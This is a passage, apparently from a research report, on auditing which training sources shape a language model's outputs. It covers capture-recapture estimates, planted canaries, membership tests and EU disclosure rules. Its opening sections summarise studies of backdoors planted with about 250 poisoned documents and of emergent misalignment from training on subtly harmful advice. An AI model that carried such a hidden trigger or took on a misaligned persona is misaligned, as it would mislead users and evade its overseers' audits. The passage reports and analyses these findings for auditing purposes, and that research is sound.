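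Poisoned documents are hard to trace. Souly and colleagues used 250 of them to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. That number was enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million parameters upwards, while 100 was not. It was enough even for the largest models, which had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and an even smaller share of the largest model's, so a catalogue with 99.999% of the largest model's training text could still lack all of them.

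Sampling outputs would probably miss the poisoned documents too. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if it did, a tracer would probably find no match, because the poisoned documents contained random tokens and the model would generate its own random tokens. The estimated share of output from these documents would therefore be close to zero. That estimate is fair for ordinary use, but it doesn't cover what the model does when someone uses the trigger.

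### Tracing a misaligned persona

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice from the same fields.

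The team looked for internal features that became more active after the harmful training, such as one that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant. Strengthening one of these features in an otherwise well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. The features already existed before the harmful training, so the team asked which pretraining documents might have formed them. Because the models' pretraining data isn't public, the team ranked a million web documents from an open corpus by how strongly each one activated the features. Stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power appeared repeatedly among the highest-ranked documents.

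Training the models on these human-written villain documents didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on questions and answers that another language model wrote, using the same documents as inspiration, raised the rate to as much as 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. When the inspiration came from randomly chosen documents instead, the rate for the same model and training setting was 4.0%, so the villain documents contributed something beyond the question-and-answer format.

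Vetter's team caution that the link between a document and a feature is only a correlation, because a document can strongly activate a feature without having taught it to the model. The documents may not even have been in the models' training data. Testing for causation would mean adding or removing such documents during pretraining, which the team lacked the resources to do. The method also always ranks some documents at the top, even if the real cause is missing from the corpus, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that they had found the source.

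The team suggests that the later training may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, the behaviour needs both stages, just as the evasive model needs both sets of dialogues. Removing the harmful advice would end the misalignment, so an auditor might conclude that pretraining had no part in it.

### Further training changes what comes out

A model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it further, whereas animals can die or move between two trapping sessions. But further training can change a model's outputs drastically. Nasr and colleagues asked the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a few random tokens and continue, and 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to 50-token passages that matched their corpus. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, the figure was 0.85%, over 40 times as high. The prompts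 differed, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how closely the two models are related, so chat training may not explain the whole gap.

In a million tokens from the chat model, 0.02% is 200 tokens, or at most four copied passages, which is too few to estimate anything from repeat counts. The same amount of text from the sibling could contain up to 170. But the chat model still retained the material, because the team's repeated-word prompt made it emit training data about 150 times as often, or in roughly 3% of tokens. An estimate from ordinary chat would therefore greatly underestimate how much training data the model can reproduce.

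Further training can also distort the balance between known and unknown sources. Suppose 100 copied passages include 20 from unidentified sources. If chat training suppresses 90% of the passages from catalogued sources and none of the others, eight catalogued passages remain and the unidentified share rises from 20% to 71%. If it suppresses 90% of the unidentified passages instead, the share falls to 2.4%. An auditor who doesn't know what the developer suppressed can't tell which way the estimate has moved. A model may also regain knowledge it was trained to forget. Matlin and colleagues cite research in which suppressed knowledge came back after training on separate facts.

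The effect of a training passage can also become undetectable during pretraining. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 24 small models, each with one passage inserted into its training data, and matching models that differed only in that row of data. The passage was either fluent prose or random characters. Fifty training steps after the insertion, models trained on a fluent passage predicted it measurably better than their matches did, giving each of its tokens about 4% more probability on average. By the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

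The final models trained with the insertion behaved almost identically to their counterparts trained without it, but their weights still differed by 44% of the typical distance between two models with different random seeds. An auditor therefore can't expect every source to leave a measurable trace in the finished model. Single documents may still matter, because effects too small to detect could add up over millions of them. Souly's team likewise found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so the timing of a source matters as well as its content.

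### Memorised text and rare facts

A defender of these estimators could accept all this and apply them only to behaviour that can be counted in separate units, like animals in a catch. A passage that the model reproduces word for word has a recognisable origin, and a rare fact may appear in only a few documents. With a fixed model and one set of prompts, each such output might have a single source, and removing that source would stop the model from producing the output.

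An auditor tracing a long memorised passage needs to treat near copies as one source, because the model's recitation can depend on a family of similar texts. A deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a model can complete a passage even when its training data contains no exact copy. If only some of the similar texts are in the auditor's catalogue, removing either the catalogued or the uncatalogued ones may have little effect on the recitation.

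Restricting the estimate to recited text makes it less representative. Nasr and colleagues note that models are more likely to emit text that occurs many times in their training data, and that such text is more likely to be in an outsider's collection. The unidentified share is therefore probably lower among recited passages than among other outputs. The estimate also depends on the prompts. Of the passages that GPT-Neo could complete when given their real beginnings, only 35% also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from other prompts.

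Facts fit the assumptions less well. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The two names in each fact appeared together at least ten times in the training text. The model knew 20.5% of the facts. For those, the team removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, and sentences that contained only one if that name was not very common. They then retrained the model, and its accuracy fell by just 3.2 points.

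That small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The retrained model lost 261 facts, about 40% of those the full model had answered correctly, but it gained roughly 160 that the full model had got wrong. The team attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, a model may be more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic if Warsaw is gone from the training data. Removing the sources of one fact can therefore change the answer to a question about another.

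The model still answered correctly on the other 60% of the known facts. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, since people and places have many names, but the model could also have inferred some answers from related text. Random guessing can't explain the result, because it would have been right only 0.04% of the time.

Influence scores were hard to interpret even for facts that did depend on the removed sentences. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, only 19% contained both names, while 66% contained just one. The scoring method favours very short sentences, which may account for some of those with just one name. The team used a single random seed and tested only small models, so larger ones might behave differently.

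The team also left out facts that appeared together fewer than ten times, because it expected the model to have too little evidence to learn them. The rarest facts, for which the single-source assumption is most plausible, therefore remain untested. For the more common facts, an auditor who treated the sentences stating a fact as its only source would often credit text that the model did not need.

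## Testing an estimate by hiding sources that are known

An audit's own counts can't show whether its assumptions hold. But an auditor can try the same method on a model whose training corpus is public, such as OLMo, Pythia or SmolLM, and pretend not to have part of that corpus. The test has five steps:

1. Generate a large pool of outputs from the same kinds of prompt as in the real audit, and trace them all against the full corpus.
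2. Hide some of the sources. The true unidentified share is now the fraction of outputs that match a hidden source and no visible one.
3. Run the whole estimate on 1,000 outputs from the pool using only the visible sources. This includes measuring the tracer's error rates, grouping the unmatched outputs and comparing lists.
4. Record the error, and whether the interval contains the true share.
5. Repeat with other hidden sources and other outputs.

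Tracing takes the most time, but the auditor does it only once. Davydov and colleagues have released about 20 terabytes of passages and search indexes for the SmolLM corpora, so an auditor can hide a source by deleting its passages from the search results. But the tracer has to keep every match. If it keeps only ten documents per passage, as OLMoTrace does, hiding those ten could make a widely copied text seem to have no visible source.

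The auditor needs to fix all the settings before seeing any true shares, because otherwise settings that happen to suit one corpus will score well. Two hundred repetitions are enough to detect intervals whose coverage is badly wrong. If coverage is 95%, between about 184 and 196 of the 200 intervals should contain the true share.

The test can't show how the estimate handles outputs that paraphrase a hidden book so freely that the tracer finds no match even in the full corpus. Those outputs aren't counted in the true share.

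### Random gaps and missing categories

Hiding documents at random is the simplest choice, but it makes the test too easy for estimates based on two lists, because every document then has an equal chance of staying in the catalogue, as those estimates assume.

Suppose 1,000 outputs have a source in the full corpus, 800 of them in web pages and 200 in books. A second collection matches 400 of the web outputs but only 20 of the book outputs. If the auditor hides a fifth of the documents at random, the catalogue will match about 800 outputs, and about 336 of these will also match the second collection. The estimated total is 800 × 420 / 336 = 1,000, which is correct. If the auditor hides all the books instead, the catalogue again matches 800 outputs, but 400 of these also match the second collection. The estimated total is then 800 × 420 / 400 = 840, so the estimate for the hidden books is 40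 outputs instead of 200.

The second collection was poor at finding books in both tests, but only the second test showed this. Real gaps are usually like the one in the second test, because a developer is more likely to withhold its licensed books or its private code than a random tenth of its documents.

Estimates based only on repeat counts should fail both tests, because they leave out unmatched outputs. If the auditor in the earlier example hid half the matched sources at random, about 310 of the 620 matches and 15 or 16 of the 31 singletons would remain, and the estimate would still be 5%.

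A study of citations in mathematics textbooks, which Takamatsu and colleagues summarise, shows how much the type of gap can matter. The researchers had a complete record of which items cited which, and 821 items were never cited. They deleted citations and tried to recover that number. Deleting citations makes some cited items look uncited, so a simple count is too high.

If each citation survives with probability q, their correction adds up a score for every item:

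corrected count = Σ sᵏ, where s = −(1 − q) / q

Here k is the number of surviving citations to the item. With q = 0.9, s is −1/9. An item with no surviving citations scores 1, an item with one scores −1/9, and an item with two scores 1/81. An item that really has one citation has a 10% chance of losing it and scoring 1, and a 90% chance of keeping it and scoring −1/9, so its average score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The average is zero for any item with at least one real citation, and an item with none always scores 1, so the corrected count is right on average.

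The correction is another form of the Good-Toulmin series. It takes the observed number of uncited items and subtracts a forecast of how many would gain a first citation if the deleted citations were restored. Like the series, it becomes unstable when the missing part is larger than the visible part, because s is then below −1 and its powers grow in magnitude.

| How the citations were deleted | Uncorrected count | Corrected count | True number |
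|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 10% of them | 889.1 | 821.4 | 821 |
| Citations between different books | 878 | 494.3 | 821 |

When the researchers deleted citations at random, the correction removed almost all of the error. When they deleted only citations between books, the same correction subtracted about 384 items when it should have subtracted 57. This is probably because the formula treats each item with one surviving citation as a sign that similar items have lost theirs. Many of these single citations came from within the same book, where nothing was missing.

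The researchers also derived a version that corrects each type of citation separately. The analyst must know the fraction q of each type that survived, and the formula fails if a whole type is missing because it then divides by zero. Takamatsu's team met this problem in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had 454,574 parts that no other file used. But 96.5% of these were used within their own file, which no reweighting of the uses between files could have shown. The team had to record these uses directly from the compiled proof.

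An auditor can hide each category in turn, such as books, code, news and encyclopedias, and report the worst error as well as the average. The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. Most of what OLMo 3 wrote without a prompt looked like code, so hiding code would create a large gap in a test with empty prompts and probably a much smaller one with everyday questions.

A corpus has few categories, so these tests can't establish coverage precisely. If the intervals contain the true share for all seven categories tested, their real coverage could still be as low as 65%, even if we treat the categories as a random sample of possible gaps. It would take 59 successes in a row to rule out coverage below 95% with 95% confidence.

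### A forecast checked against new text

In *Forking*, Good-Turing forecasts of new continuations were too low. The paper includes a test in which the hidden text was of the same general kind as the visible text. The researchers counted which tokens followed each two-token and three-token context in about 50 million tokens of training text, then measured how often, in a second batch of about 49 million tokens, these contexts were followed by a token that had not followed them in the first.

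The estimator predicts how often a context that occurred once will have a new continuation the next time it occurs. It does this by taking contexts that occurred twice and removing one of the two occurrences. The removed continuation counts as new if it differs from the one that remains. This happened for 69.9% of the two-token contexts that occurred twice, so the forecast was 69.9%. In the second batch, 79.0% of the continuations were new.

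The researchers repeated this for 18 frequency bands, covering contexts that occurred between once and 1,000 times. For two-token contexts, the forecast was between 87.0% and 88.5% of the true level in every band. For three-token contexts, it was between 85.7% and 93.7%. A difference between the two batches could explain some of the shortfall, but a similar one appeared when the researchers split the first batch in two and used one half to predict the other.

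Natural text therefore doesn't behave like a series of independent draws, probably because documents repeat themselves. If an article contains "the city of" twice, the same name probably follows both times, which makes the phrase look more predictable than it is. In a new batch, the next occurrence usually comes from an article about a different city.

An auditor's estimate could be too low for the same reason if several outputs draw on one document. If the 24% missing mass estimated in the earlier example were also about 0.88 of the true level, the true figure would be about 27%, close to the top of the narrow interval of 20.4% to 27.6%. The auditor could count each source once per prompt, as before, and see whether the shortfall in the hiding test disappears. This would be better than dividing every estimate by 0.88, because that ratio comes from one corpus and differs between two-token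 and three-token contexts.

This was also a favourable test for Good-Turing, because new continuations were easy to recognise, the labels contained no tracing errors, and no category was missing. The error was still about 12%, which is a reason to expect larger errors in an audit.

### Planted sequences

Researchers can also add known sources to the training data instead of hiding ones already there. This is like releasing a known number of marked fish into a lake and counting how many are caught.

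*Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method* describes a test of this kind in the 1990 US census. The Census Bureau counted people at street sites late at night, and it sponsored independent studies that stationed observers at some of the sites. The enumerators should have counted the observers too, so the fraction of observers they missed indicates how many homeless people they missed. Hopper (1992) placed observers at 41 sites in lower Manhattan and concluded in *Counting the Homeless* that the count fell short, partly because sleeping people were hidden from view.

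Hopper, Shinn and colleagues (2008) ran a later test in New York, described in *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods*. Decoys at 29% of the sites reported that the enumerators had missed them. If enumerators missed 29% of everyone in view, a count of 1,000 would imply about 1,400 people. The decoys couldn't represent homeless people who were out of view, so the team used a separate survey to estimate how many there were.

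A planted text sequence is called a canary, or a copyright trap when a rights holder uses it to detect copying of a work. Researchers measure detection with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted sequence gets a higher detection score than a similar sequence that was never planted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted artificial passages in public-domain books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on three trillion tokens. For 100-token passages, detection had an AUC of 0.748 when a passage appeared 1,000 times in a book, 0.639 when it appeared 100 times, and 0.550 when it appeared once. Passages of 25 tokens were close to undetectable even with 1,000 copies, with an AUC of 0.557. Passages to which another language model assigned low probability were easier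 to detect than predictable ones.

Other models memorise planted text far more easily. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of open models, choosing at random which texts to insert and how often. The table shows the best AUC among four detection methods for an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

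| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An auditor can roughly convert an AUC into a detection rate. If the scores of planted and unplanted sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects about 98% of sequences at an AUC of 0.996, 24% at 0.748 and 7% at 0.545. An auditor who measured detection with canaries that appeared 64 times would conclude that the test detects almost all of them. The same test would miss 93% of the book passages that appeared once, and many ordinary documents appear once.

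Planted sequences therefore have to resemble the sources they stand for in length, style and number of copies, and they have to cover every category. *Does demography have a role in measuring homelessness?* notes that decoys can improve the total count but don't provide a demographic breakdown. Similarly, sequences planted only in web pages would provide no detection rate for books.

Cleaning the training data can remove the markers too. Some developers delete repeated passages, which would remove most copies of a trap repeated word for word. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting near copies instead, which a search for exact repeats would miss. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole text has been paraphrased. But it derives the strength of its canaries from earlier studies, so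 this figure is weaker evidence than a measurement on a newly trained model. *Train Once, Answer All* compares several types of canary in a single training run and finds clear differences. Comparing a model's error on ordinary training text and test text gave no useful signal when the training text had few repeats.

The Hubble models can also be used to test an estimate of causal share, which hiding sources alone can't do. For each model with inserted text, Wei's team trained a counterpart on the same corpus without the insertions. The difference in behaviour between the two models is the causal share of all the inserted text. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the question sets. An auditor could leave the inserted texts out of the catalogue, estimate their influence from outputs, and compare the result with the known difference.

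### From an open model to a closed one

Passing the test shows that the whole procedure, including the tracer, can recover one kind of gap in one model with one set of prompts. If the hidden sources were chosen at random, a pass shows little more than that the calculations are correct and the tracer works. If the estimate also passes when whole categories are hidden, the auditor has some evidence that the second list reaches sources outside the catalogue.

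A failure is usually more informative than a success. If a method can't find books that an auditor has hidden from it, there is little reason to trust it to find books that a developer has hidden. To look for the cause, the auditor can replace the tracer's labels with the correct ones for planted text. If the error disappears, the tracer caused it; otherwise the problem lies in the estimator or its assumptions, as when Theodoro's intervals failed although the records matched exactly. A failure can be misleading if the open model is too small to reproduce much of its training data, because the auditor then has too few matches to test anything.

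A method that works on one model may fail on another. Before testing their traps, Meeus and colleagues tried two existing methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a book. One had reached an AUC of 0.86 on OpenLLaMA in earlier work, but only 0.513 on the new model. The other fell from 0.88 on GPT-3 to 0.524. Meeus's team attributes this to a smaller model and a large corpus, which reduce memorisation.

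Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorised text from fewer copies, and that the same number of copies produced weaker memorisation when the corpus was larger. When text they inserted appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorised it, whereas text from the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. A developer that saves its best licensed material for the end of training could therefore have a model that reproduces unidentified sources much more than an open model would suggest.

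An auditor can't predict a detection rate from frequency alone. Meeus's traps with 1,000 copies were about five times as frequent as Wei's texts with 64 copies, after allowing for corpus size and repeated passes, yet they were much harder to detect. The models differed in size, and the texts differed in style and in how the copies were spread, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Running the hiding test on several open models of different sizes would show whether the error is stable. If the error changes steadily with size, the auditor has a reason not to apply any single figure to a much larger closed model.

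Private sources are harder to imitate, because everything in an open corpus is public. The closest approximation is to remove the hidden category from the second list too. In the example with 200 book outputs, the second collection would then match 400 outputs, all from web pages in the catalogue. The estimated total would be 800 × 400 / 400 = 800, so the estimate for the hidden books would be zero.

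## What each level of access lets an auditor claim

What an auditor can claim depends mainly on how much the developer lets them see. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to training data into levels: written descriptions of the data, yes-or-no answers about particular documents, access to part of the data, and access to all of it. Many auditors have none of these and can only send prompts to the model.

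### Queries only

An auditor who can only query the model has no training data to search and has to supply the texts to test, such as a newspaper's archive. If the model returns token probabilities, the auditor can compare those for each passage with those for matched controls. If it returns only text, the auditor can test whether the model can restore the words in a passage that are hardest to guess from context. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) used this test to identify texts that models such as GPT-4 had memorised.

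Any such method needs controls. Cooper and colleagues examined an earlier method that searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the method counts the sentence as memorised. Llama 2 13B met this test for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper's team then got the same result with a remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after Llama 2's training ended. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

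Suppose an auditor tests whether a model has memorised any of 5,000 articles, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 60 pass. About five would pass by chance even if the developer had used none of them, so the developer probably trained on at least about 55 of these articles or near copies of them. The number could be higher because a model can train on an article without memorising it, so the 4,940 failures are not evidence that the developer left those articles out. Queries alone therefore can't set an upper limit below 100% on the share of outputs from unidentified sources.

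A membership test checks whether a model predicts a text slightly better than it would if the text had not been in its training data, which is a weaker signal than memorisation. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this signal fades as the training data grows. It scored the usual test, which sets a cut-off for the model's prediction error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the test scored 0.96 when the training data was about 19 million sequences of 64 tokens, and 0.55 when it was 171 million sequences, or about seven tokens per parameter. From results like these, the paper predicts that the test won't work on an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. A recent model it mentions, with 8 billion parameters and 15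 trillion training tokens, has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

An auditor can still combine many weak signals. In the Hubble experiments, the best AUC for book passages that appeared once was 0.545, which corresponds to an average gap of about 0.16 standard deviations between planted and unplanted passages. That gap is too small to detect from a single passage. But with 1,000 articles from one publisher and 1,000 controls, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.045, so a gap of 0.16 would be easy to detect. The gap is probably smaller in newer models, since the Hubble model had only about 60 training tokens per parameter. The controls also have to match closely, because a slight difference in date or subject could produce the same gap. A positive result would show that the developer used some of the publisher's articles, but not which ones or how many.

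### The model's size and its tokeniser

If the developer publishes the number of parameters, the auditor can estimate how much text the model could have stored. Morris's team trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences that a model could learn only by memorising. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it without the model took 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The team calculated how many fewer bits were needed with the trained model's predictions, and used that saving to measure how much the model had memorised. This amount rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

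At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If a novel of 130,000 tokens takes three bits per token to store, the model could hold about 74,000 novels. But if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have stored more than a small fraction of its training text.

The 3.6-gigabyte ceiling comes from experiments, and Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the best possible weights. Models with more precise weights stored slightly more, 3.83 bits per parameter on average. The size of the weights themselves is the only ceiling that doesn't depend on such experiments, and it is 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each.

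Neither figure sets an upper limit on how much a source can influence behaviour. The capacity estimate covers what a model stores about particular texts, not the general patterns it learns from them. A rule such as "write gibberish after this phrase" takes very little space to store.

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can reveal something about the data mixture. Developers often build one by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were more common in that sample.

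Suppose the pair "th" occurs 20 times per thousand pairs in ordinary prose and twice in computer code, while "()" never occurs in prose and occurs 22 times in code. If the tokeniser merged "th" first and the share of prose in the sample was a, then:

20a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 22(1 − a)

So a is at least 0.5, which means at least half the sample was prose. A real tokeniser has thousands of merges. Each merge gives many comparisons like this one, which together can narrow the range considerably.

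This method works only for categories the auditor names in advance, because they need sample text from each one to count the pairs. If the developer used court transcripts and the auditor didn't list them, the calculation would probably count them as prose. The result also describes the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the training corpus, especially if the developer reused an older tokeniser. An auditor can use the method to check a developer's stated proportions of code or French, but not to discover an unknown kind of source.

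### A partial corpus

An auditor with part of the corpus can set an upper limit on the share of the model's output that comes from unidentified sources. In the audit of 1,000 outputs, the limit was 25%, or about 30% after allowing for random error in the sample and in the two tests of the tracer. This limit holds only if the auditor has measured the tracer's miss rate correctly. To set a lower limit above zero, the auditor needs a second list of sources and a good reason to think that being on one list doesn't make a source less likely to be on the other.

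The ceiling is valid however the auditor obtained that part of the corpus, but a developer's hand-picked documents can't represent the rest. Shen and colleagues note that a developer might provide samples of the data used in each phase of training. An auditor can test whether the developer trained the model on them by comparing how well the model predicts them with how well it predicts text from outside the training data. Checking whether the developer has disclosed everything is much harder, because the auditor has to know what to test for.

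The developer might instead answer membership queries, which ask whether a particular document is in the corpus. Suppose a publisher picks 300 of its 10,000 articles at random and the developer confirms that 90 are in the corpus. The publisher can estimate that the developer used about 30% of the archive, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 35%. This gives both a lower and an upper bound, but only for the publisher's articles, and only if the developer answers truthfully. Shen's team points out that nobody can verify the answers without access to the data, and that no current policy requires developers to answer such queries.

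### The developer's summary

An auditor can use a developer's summary to limit how much training text could be outside the auditor's catalogue, if the summary gives an accurate total. Suppose the summary puts the corpus at 1 to 10 trillion tokens, and the auditor has 0.8 trillion tokens that the developer is known to have used. Between 20% and 92% of the text is then outside the catalogue. If the developer reports only "more than 10 trillion", the auditor can't set an upper limit below 100%.

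The European Union requires a summary of this kind. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must describe its public and private datasets, name its crawlers, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The template for the summary asks for less detail about some sources to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges for dataset size and composition, where the group had proposed precise figures.

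Even a provider that complies fully can therefore leave 90% of its scraped domains unnamed. The top domains may supply most of the text, but the list would work poorly for capture-recapture because minor websites have no chance of being on it.

The summaries published so far contain less than the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in August 2026 and estimates that about 20 more were missing. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named datasets such as Common Crawl but not the version they used, so an auditor can't look up which pages it contained. Google covered whole families of models with one document despite significant differences in how it had trained them.

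The AI Accountability Lab also noticed that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. If providers avoid naming disputed sources, an auditor who compares their summaries with court filings will overestimate the number of missing sources.

### Random draws from the real corpus

The estimates from overlapping lists depend on an odds ratio that the auditor can't determine from the data. Picking documents from the real corpus with a random number generator removes this problem. A document's chance of selection then can't depend on whether the developer disclosed it, so the two lists are independent.

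Suppose the auditor draws 300 documents at random and finds all of them on the developer's disclosed list. If a share u of the corpus were undisclosed, the chance of this result would be (1 − u)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If an auditor draws 300 documents at random and finds none that are undisclosed, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the documents in the corpus are undisclosed. After n such draws the upper bound is about 3/n, so 3,000 draws would lower it to 0.1%. The size of the corpus makes almost no difference.

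If some of the draws are undisclosed, the auditor can also claim a lower bound. Six undisclosed documents out of 300 would give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. Output-based methods could not give such a bound without an assumption about dependence.

The result is useful only if the disclosed list is specific. If its only entry is "publicly available web pages", almost every draw will appear to be on it. Near copies can cause a similar error. If a fifth of the undisclosed documents are similar enough to something on the list to be mistaken for it, the ceiling rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

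The auditor also has to decide whether to sample documents or positions in the text. If undisclosed books make up 1% of the documents but are 50 times as long as the others, they make up about a third of the text. Sampling random positions in the text that the model processed would bound the share of training text rather than the share of documents, and would account for sources that the developer repeated. Post-training data needs a separate sample, since a sample of pretraining documents provides no information about it.

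Showing that only a very small share of training documents is undisclosed does not limit how much those documents could affect the model's behaviour. One per cent of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents is 32 million, and 250 can be enough to install a backdoor. The auditor would need about 38 million random draws from a corpus that size to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 documents. A computer could check that many against a disclosed list, but the developer would have to allow it. Even then, finding one undisclosed document would show only that the list was incomplete, not that the document had changed the model's behaviour.

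A larger random sample can, however, help the auditor estimate the output share. In the audit of 1,000 outputs, 750 really came from the catalogue and 100 from unidentified sources. Suppose the developer lets the auditor search a random tenth of the corpus. If each output has one source, the sample will contain the sources of about 75 outputs from the first group and 10 from the second. The tracer misses a fifth of these, which leaves 60 and 8 correct matches. The auditor can tell the two groups apart by looking up the matched documents in the catalogue. There are 8 outputs from unidentified sources for every 60 from the catalogue, so the estimated number from unidentified sources is 750 × 8 / 60 = 100, or 10% of all outputs.

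The 95% interval is wide, roughly 4% to 21%, but the auditor doesn't have to guess an odds ratio. The auditor must still assume that the tracer misses both kinds of source equally often, and correct for widely copied text, which is more likely to have a copy in the sample.

All these results fail if the developer withholds part of the corpus from the draw. If 5% of the documents are in a separate system that the auditor never sees, 300 clean draws show only that the undisclosed share of the other 95% is at most about 1%. The undisclosed share of the whole corpus could be almost 6%, and the auditor could not tell from the draws.

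Two precautions make withholding harder. The auditor can check that the amount of text available for sampling matches the number of training tokens in the developer's logs. The developer can also hand over a digital fingerprint of the whole corpus before the auditor chooses the random numbers. Because the fingerprint changes if any document changes, the developer can't replace an awkward document unnoticed after seeing which ones the auditor picked. The fingerprint doesn't stop the developer from leaving documents out beforehand.

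Regulators have used random samples to check disclosures before. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that labels on 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture still abandoned random sampling as a way to verify food labels, so this method depends on a regulator willing to keep paying for it.

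### Full training records

If the records are complete and accurate, no source is unidentified. The auditor can count each source's share of the text exactly, and can measure a group's causal share by having the developer retrain the model without it. Retraining is expensive, so this is practical only for small models or a few groups, and the shares measured for separate groups may not add up to their combined share. Such access is rare. None of the 41 model entries that Islam and Zaman audited listed an outside party with direct access to the data.

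The auditor can check the records by repeating parts of the training. This requires the training code, the exact order of the documents, and copies of the weights that the developer saved at regular intervals. The auditor starts from one saved copy, trains it on the recorded documents, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the training run has 1,000 stretches between saved copies and the auditor repeats 100 chosen at random without finding a mismatch, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the stretches have false records. This takes a tenth of the computation of the original training.

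The match will usually be approximate, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The auditor therefore has to set a tolerance, and the effect of a few extra documents might be small enough to fall within it.

Saved copies also make membership tests more useful. When Speck and Shepard inserted a single passage, they could detect its effect 50 training steps later but not in the finished model. If a developer saved the weights often enough, an auditor could test whether each copy predicts the documents recorded just before it was saved better than it predicts matched controls.

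Even accurate records can leave sources unidentified when a developer trains on text written by another model. The records will include that text but not the documents that shaped the other model. Experiments on subliminal learning show that a trait can pass between models through apparently unrelated text. A developer that starts from another company's weights has the same gap in its records.

### Wording the finding

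The table gives a sentence for each level of access, using the invented figures above. For full records, it uses the example of the developer who retrained a customer-service model without 200 sample dialogues.

| Access | A sentence the evidence supports | A sentence that overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | "Of 5,000 articles tested, 60 passed a test that about five would pass by chance, so the developer probably trained on at least some of them." | "The developer did not train on the other 4,940 articles." |
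| Partial corpus | "For these prompts, at most about 30% of outputs came from sources outside our catalogue, if our tests of the tracer are representative." | "Thirty per cent of the model's behaviour comes from secret data." |
| Developer's summary | "If the summary is accurate, between 20% and 92% of the training text is outside our catalogue." | "The summary accounts for all the training data." |
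| Random draws | "With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the documents open to our draw are missing from the disclosed list." | "Undisclosed data accounts for at most 1% of the model's behaviour." |
| Full records | "Retraining without these 200 dialogues lowered the rate of evasive answers from 30% to 6% on the questions we tested." | "These dialogues cause 80% of the evasive answers, and all other sources together cause 20%." |

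The last overclaim assumes that causal shares add up to 100%. The retraining result shows only the effect of one removal, so an auditor can't use it to attribute the remaining 20% to anything.

### What the law gives auditors in late 2026

EU law gives most auditors only the published summary. Providers have had to publish one for each new model since August 2025. The European Commission gives providers of models on the market before then until August 2027, and lets them leave out information that is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve if they explain the gap.

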